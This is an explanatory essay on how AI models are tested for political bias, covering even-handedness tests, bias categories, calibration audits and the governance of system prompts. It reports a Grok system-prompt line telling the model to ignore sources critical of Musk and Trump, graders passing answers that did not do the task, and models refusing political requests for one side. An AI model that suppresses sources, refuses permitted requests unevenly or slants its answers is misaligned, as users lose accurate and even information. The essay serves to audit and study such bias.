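Training can improve calibration on questions with known answers, but developers won't know whether it helps with live political disputes until they test the finished assistant. AI companies and academics have published several political tests since 2025. Most measure whether an assistant treats both sides alike, which is easier to check than whether its verdicts are right.

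### Matched requests from left and right

In November 2025 Anthropic released a test of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. In each pair, a user requests the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an argument about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether both requests get equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence. The other two are how often the tested model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

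In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its assistant) and the others with one.

Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. A model can therefore score well while giving many one-sided answers, as long as it argues the other side just as well. A user who asks only one side's question doesn't see the answer to the other.

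Anthropic also checked whether the choice of grader mattered. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of their even-handedness verdicts, whereas human graders agreed only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. This agreement makes the scores more repeatable, but two models can make the same mistake. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

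### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

| Kind of bias | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts |
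| User escalation | Amplifying the political slant of the question |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one view where several legitimate ones exist |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

OpenAI's models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower on bias than earlier models. When bias appeared, it mostly took the form of personal opinion, asymmetric coverage or escalation.

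OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude are specifically about elections or voting. If ChatGPT's share is similar and all its biased responses are about these topics, up to 2% of its answers about them could be biased.

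### How neutral the answers look

Another approach is to ask the public. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which more than 10,000 Americans judged 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, they saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Democrats saw this slant too, though Republicans thought it was stronger. People saw the most slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those from xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people saw less bias and trusted the answers more.

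This is good evidence of how people perceived the models of early 2025 on questions such as whether to keep the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts but differ on values. Users' perceptions would be a poor way to grade an answer about election fraud. Hall himself says that answers users consider neutral may be factually wrong, and that correct answers may not seem neutral.

Researchers in Sweden instead compared models with political parties. They analysed about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 political issues, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Five of the models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. The middle is a sensible default for an essay on tax, but the parties' average position is not evidence of whether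 a vaccine is safe.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 in October. The site found no count of the prompt pairs, named grader or margin of error for those scores. It ran its own small test on Sonnet and Haiku, which passed 34 to 36 of 36 pairs.

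When scores reach 99%, a test can hardly distinguish good models from better ones. A stricter test may still find large differences in how a model treats the two sides. Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's prompts alongside their own test of framing, in which a judge looks for 38 techniques of slanted writing:

| Model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's prompts | Consistency of framing |
|---|---|---|
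| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

Both tests rank these four models in the same order, so they probably measure related things. But GPT-5.5, which scored 90%, still wrote a strong critique of Christianity and declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam" when the researchers made the same request about each.

How people use an assistant can also change its answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports that 160 Americans put election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November 2026. Each participant asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the answers from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), without being told which ones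 used memory.

In preliminary results, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations when memory was on. This average effect is small, but some individual changes were large. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Developers who test a model through its programming interface (API) would normally miss this effect because the model has no information about the tester.

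OpenAI's test also leaves out web search. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. In 48.2% of the answers, the chatbot cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but anyone can open the cited pages and check who runs them.

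*Polistemics* (2026) comes closest to measuring partisan differences in calibration. It tested how well models convey the positions of political parties in Germany and the Netherlands. When the models had good information, scores for the German parties were all between 94% and 99%. When the information was vague, contradictory or missing, the differences between parties grew. The average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring party was 4.7 percentage points for GPT, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. Most of this gap came from differences in calibration and faithfulness to the sources, and very little from impartiality, so a model can apparently sound fair to every party while handling uncertainty worse for some of them.

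### How a model can pass and still be wrong

Suppose that in March 2020 an assistant told everyone who asked that the lab leak was a debunked conspiracy theory. It was polite, offered no political opinions and gave Republicans and Democrats the same answer. That answer would not have counted as invalidating the user on OpenAI's test, which excludes disagreement about facts. It would have failed on asymmetric coverage only if the grader considered the lab leak theory a legitimate view, and a grader trained on the same news articles as the assistant might not have.

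The same assistant could have passed Anthropic's test by writing equally good essays for and against the laboratory hypothesis when asked. Neither essay would have shown how likely the assistant thought the hypothesis was. Survey respondents who had read the same newspapers might also have found its answer neutral.

An accurate assistant can also lose points, because Anthropic's grader scores paired responses on whether their evidence is similarly strong. An honest essay claiming that fraud decided the 2020 election can't match the evidence in one claiming that it did not, so the pair would probably get a low score for similarity. This problem is smaller for policy questions, which make up most of Anthropic's prompts. The company acknowledges that other measures of bias could give quite different results.

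### An audit for contested labels

An audit of how assistants judge contested labels could combine four tests:

| Test | What auditors change | What a good assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The date on which the evidence stops | States confidence that matches how often such claims later prove true |
| Swapped issuers | The body that applied the label | Adjusts only as far as each body's record justifies |
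| Swapped parties | The party that the claim helps | Keeps the same confidence |
| Repeated questions | The day, the wording and the account | Keeps the same answer unless the evidence has changed |

The retrospective test has the same design as the proposal for training on past disputes. For ivermectin, auditors could give the assistant the studies published by the start of 2021 and score its answer against the large trials that followed. They would do the same for hundreds of other claims.

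When auditors swap the issuer of a label, they need to know how much the label should change the assistant's confidence. If an issuer's record means that its label should raise the probability that a claim is false from 50% to 89%, an assistant that goes to 99% defers too much, and one that only goes to 55% nearly ignores the label. To test whether the assistant is reacting to the issuer's name, auditors could attach the same stated record to the CDC, a foreign ministry and an invented agency, and check whether the assistant's confidence still differs.

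Swapping parties is easier with invented cases than with real claims, because the evidence about a real Democratic scandal is never identical to the evidence about a Republican one. Auditors could write a report on a fictional county where officials counted 212 ballots without signatures and the winner led by 150 votes, then change only the winner's party. The assistant should give the same probability that the ballots changed the result in both versions.

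Asking the same question repeatedly reveals changes that nobody has announced, such as the America.gov chatbot's overnight refusals. A single refusal proves little, since a chatbot may already refuse one time in five. But if it refuses 4 times out of 20 on Monday and 17 out of 20 on Tuesday, chance is not a plausible explanation. Auditors should also vary the wording. Anthropic used three versions of each of more than 200 questions about the midterms when it checked how often Claude searched the web.

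### The partisan calibration gap

Auditors can summarise the retrospective tests in one number, the partisan calibration gap. For each political side, they take the claims that side favours and calculate:

calibration error = average stated confidence − share of the claims that proved true

The gap is the difference between the two errors. In an invented audit:

| | Claims favoured by side A | Claims favoured by side B |
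|---|---|---|
| Average confidence that the claim is true | 30% | 45% |
| Share that proved true | 40% | 40% |
| Calibration error | −10 points | +5 points |

The gap is 5 − (−10) = 15 points. This assistant is too sceptical of side A's claims and slightly too trusting of side B's.

The gap doesn't penalise an assistant for rejecting more claims from one side when it applies the same standard to both. If 20% of side A's claims and 40% of side B's prove true, an assistant whose average confidence is 20% for side A's claims and 40% for side B's has a gap of zero.

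An assistant can have a gap of zero and still judge claims badly. For example, it has no gap if it is 20 points too confident about both sides' claims. It also has no gap if it answers "40%" to every question in the table's example, even though it can't tell a true claim from a false one. Auditors should therefore publish each side's error and Brier score along with the gap.

Small audits are also unreliable. With 100 independent claims per side, the margin of error on the gap in the example could be about 14 points, so a measured gap of 15 would barely be distinguishable from chance. With 400 per side, the margin would be about 7 points. Claims about the same election or outbreak tend to prove true or false together, so a real audit would need even more claims to reach the same precision.

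An assistant might also tell an auditor that a claim is 70% likely to be true but give users an answer that sounds certain. Auditors could check for this by showing people from both parties the answers that users get and asking how likely each answer makes the claim sound.

### Choosing the claims

Auditors can produce almost any gap between political sides by choosing which claims to test. If they take side A's claims from its wildest accounts and side B's from its most careful senators, they can't separate the effect of political side from the effect of how hard the claims are to judge. Claims taken from fact-checkers' archives reflect the fact-checkers' choices about what to check.

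A better source would be the questions users ask about labels. Auditors could draw these at random, survey voters to find out which party's supporters are more inclined to believe each claim, and match the two sides' claims by subject and by how much evidence was available. AI companies hold the best records of such questions. Anthropic, for example, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for its midterms post. But a company that picks the sample for its own audit can leave out embarrassing cases, so auditors need to set the sampling rule, with protections for users' privacy.

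### Deciding what proved true

The gap also depends on who writes the answer key. In the example above, 40 out of 100 claims favoured by side A proved true. Suppose the people who write the key wrongly mark ten of those 40 as false. The recorded share falls to 30%, which matches the assistant's average confidence, and the measured gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. A biased key can therefore hide the assistant's bias, especially if the assistant was trained on the same sources that the key's writers used.

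One remedy is to require people from both parties to agree on every entry. This protects against one-sided mistakes, but it also gives each party a veto. If some panel members insist that fraud decided the 2020 election, the audit loses one of the clearest claims it could include.

It would be better for the panel to agree in advance on what evidence would settle each kind of claim. For an allegation of fraud, that might be hand recounts, court findings and the number of proven illegal votes compared with the winning margin. Panel members would then commit to a standard before they knew which side it would benefit. Claims that the evidence still can't settle, such as the laboratory accident, should stay out of the score, although auditors can publish the assistant's answers for people to judge. Leaving these claims out makes the audit somewhat easier than real use.

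### When the model already knows the outcome

Suppose auditors ask two models to estimate the probability that ivermectin works against COVID-19, using only the evidence available in January 2021. One follows the instruction and estimates 15%. The other estimates 3% because it learned about the later trials in training. The drug failed in those trials, so the squared errors are 0.0225 and 0.0009. The second model's error is 25 times smaller, but the auditors still don't know how well it would judge a new drug.

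Telling a model to forget what happened is unlikely to be enough. Auditors can check for leakage by asking the same question without the documents. If the answer mentions the later trials, auditors should drop the case or test an older model. The documents can also reveal the outcome because publishers revise old web pages, so auditors need copies archived at the time. A person who knows how the dispute ended may also pick papers that supported the eventual outcome, and a fixed search of a dated archive would prevent that.

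Auditors can avoid leakage altogether by asking about disputes that are still open, storing the answers and scoring them once the evidence arrives. This method is slow. Investigators needed years to identify suspects in the Nord Stream attack, and by then a company would have replaced its assistant many times. The stored answers are still useful for judging the company, because the same gap in successive models would suggest a lasting fault in how it trains them.

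### Grok's instruction to ignore sources

A good audit result can go out of date within minutes, because a company can change an assistant's answers by editing its system prompt. In February 2025, users of xAI's Grok noticed a new line about searches in its system prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the line as "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk owned xAI and was working for Trump's administration at the time.

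The instruction excluded sources because of their conclusion, however good their evidence was, and it protected two named people. It did not require Grok to say anything false, so a user who asked who spread misinformation on X could have received an answer with accurate citations and no sign that Grok had ignored other sources. A test without web search would not have detected the exclusion.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking anyone, thinking it would help. He said that Musk was not involved and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He called the change "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). xAI removed the line after users complained. When Fortune later asked Grok about Musk, Grok answered that he amplifies disinformation.

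Outsiders can't verify Babuschkin's account of who made the change or why. Even if it is accurate, one employee was able to alter what millions of people might read about the company's owner, and no reviewer stopped it. Babuschkin said the system was "working as it should" because the prompt was open to users. That openness let users catch the problem, but only after the change had gone live.

### Published prompts and change logs

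In May 2025, after another unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI said it would publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports that two months later the company instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Newspapers do have biases, but assuming that all media viewpoints are biased treats a careful investigation and an invented story alike. Publishing the prompts didn't prevent this instruction, but it let people argue about the actual wording instead of guessing why the answers had changed.

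A published prompt is only part of what determines an answer. Companies also control the training data, the search filters and what the assistant remembers about each user. Readers cannot directly confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. They can check indirectly by asking the same questions repeatedly, since a sudden change in the answers without a change in the published prompt suggests that something else has changed.

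A change log would make these comparisons easier. For each change that affects political answers, it could list the date, the old and new wording, the reason, the person who approved it, and the audit results before and after. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale eleven days after publishing its bias results, when it added a dated note correcting the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. A company may need to keep some security instructions secret, but it doesn't need to hide an instruction about which political sources to ignore.

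Published rules also let outsiders check whether a company's models follow them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against behavioural rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. Companies have long since replaced these models, but the method still works. The method can't show that the rules are good, since an assistant told to distrust one party's claims could follow that rule perfectly.

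### Outside auditors and the risk of capture

Companies can also invite outsiders to test their models before release. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. The evaluation covered AI research, not politics. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these terms, which helps readers decide how far to trust the summary, but an auditor of political answers should be able to publish without the company editing its findings. Some audits don't need the company's permission. The Algorithms+Elections Project worked through volunteers' own accounts, so it also tested the product people actually use.

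If governments set up an official auditor, it would have the power to decide what counts as true. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) warns that political interests could capture such a body and use it for censorship or propaganda. The paper also describes how a bad verdict could last. Politicians could appoint sympathetic judges, whose rulings would become precedents. The body may then rely on AI systems that it has already certified as truthful, and those systems would repeat the original mistake. The US order on "woke AI" already creates a milder version of this risk.

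Evans and colleagues suggest protections such as having judges base their verdicts on external evidence, so that new evidence can overturn an old ruling. They also suggest letting an AI system disagree with the official verdict if it tells users when it does. For a contested label, an assistant could say that the official auditor considers the claim false, then explain why it thinks the auditor is mistaken. A rule against such answers would be an early sign of capture.

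They also propose several bodies instead of one, but point out that this gives political groups more targets. A decentralised system like Wikipedia or a prediction market might be harder to capture, but organised groups can still try, as the campaigns to vote down Community Notes showed. Limiting auditors' powers would also help. A body that can only publish its findings is less worth capturing than one that can ban a model or cancel a contract, although companies can ignore it more easily.

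Several auditors are most useful if each publishes its full list of claims, its answer key and the assistant's answers. Suppose a conservative institute, a liberal one and a university each write their own key for the same 800 claims. If the assistant is too sceptical of conservative claims under all three keys, the company will find it hard to blame the auditors. If it is too sceptical of conservative claims under one key and of liberal claims under another, the auditors disagree about the facts, and readers can look up the claims on which they differ.
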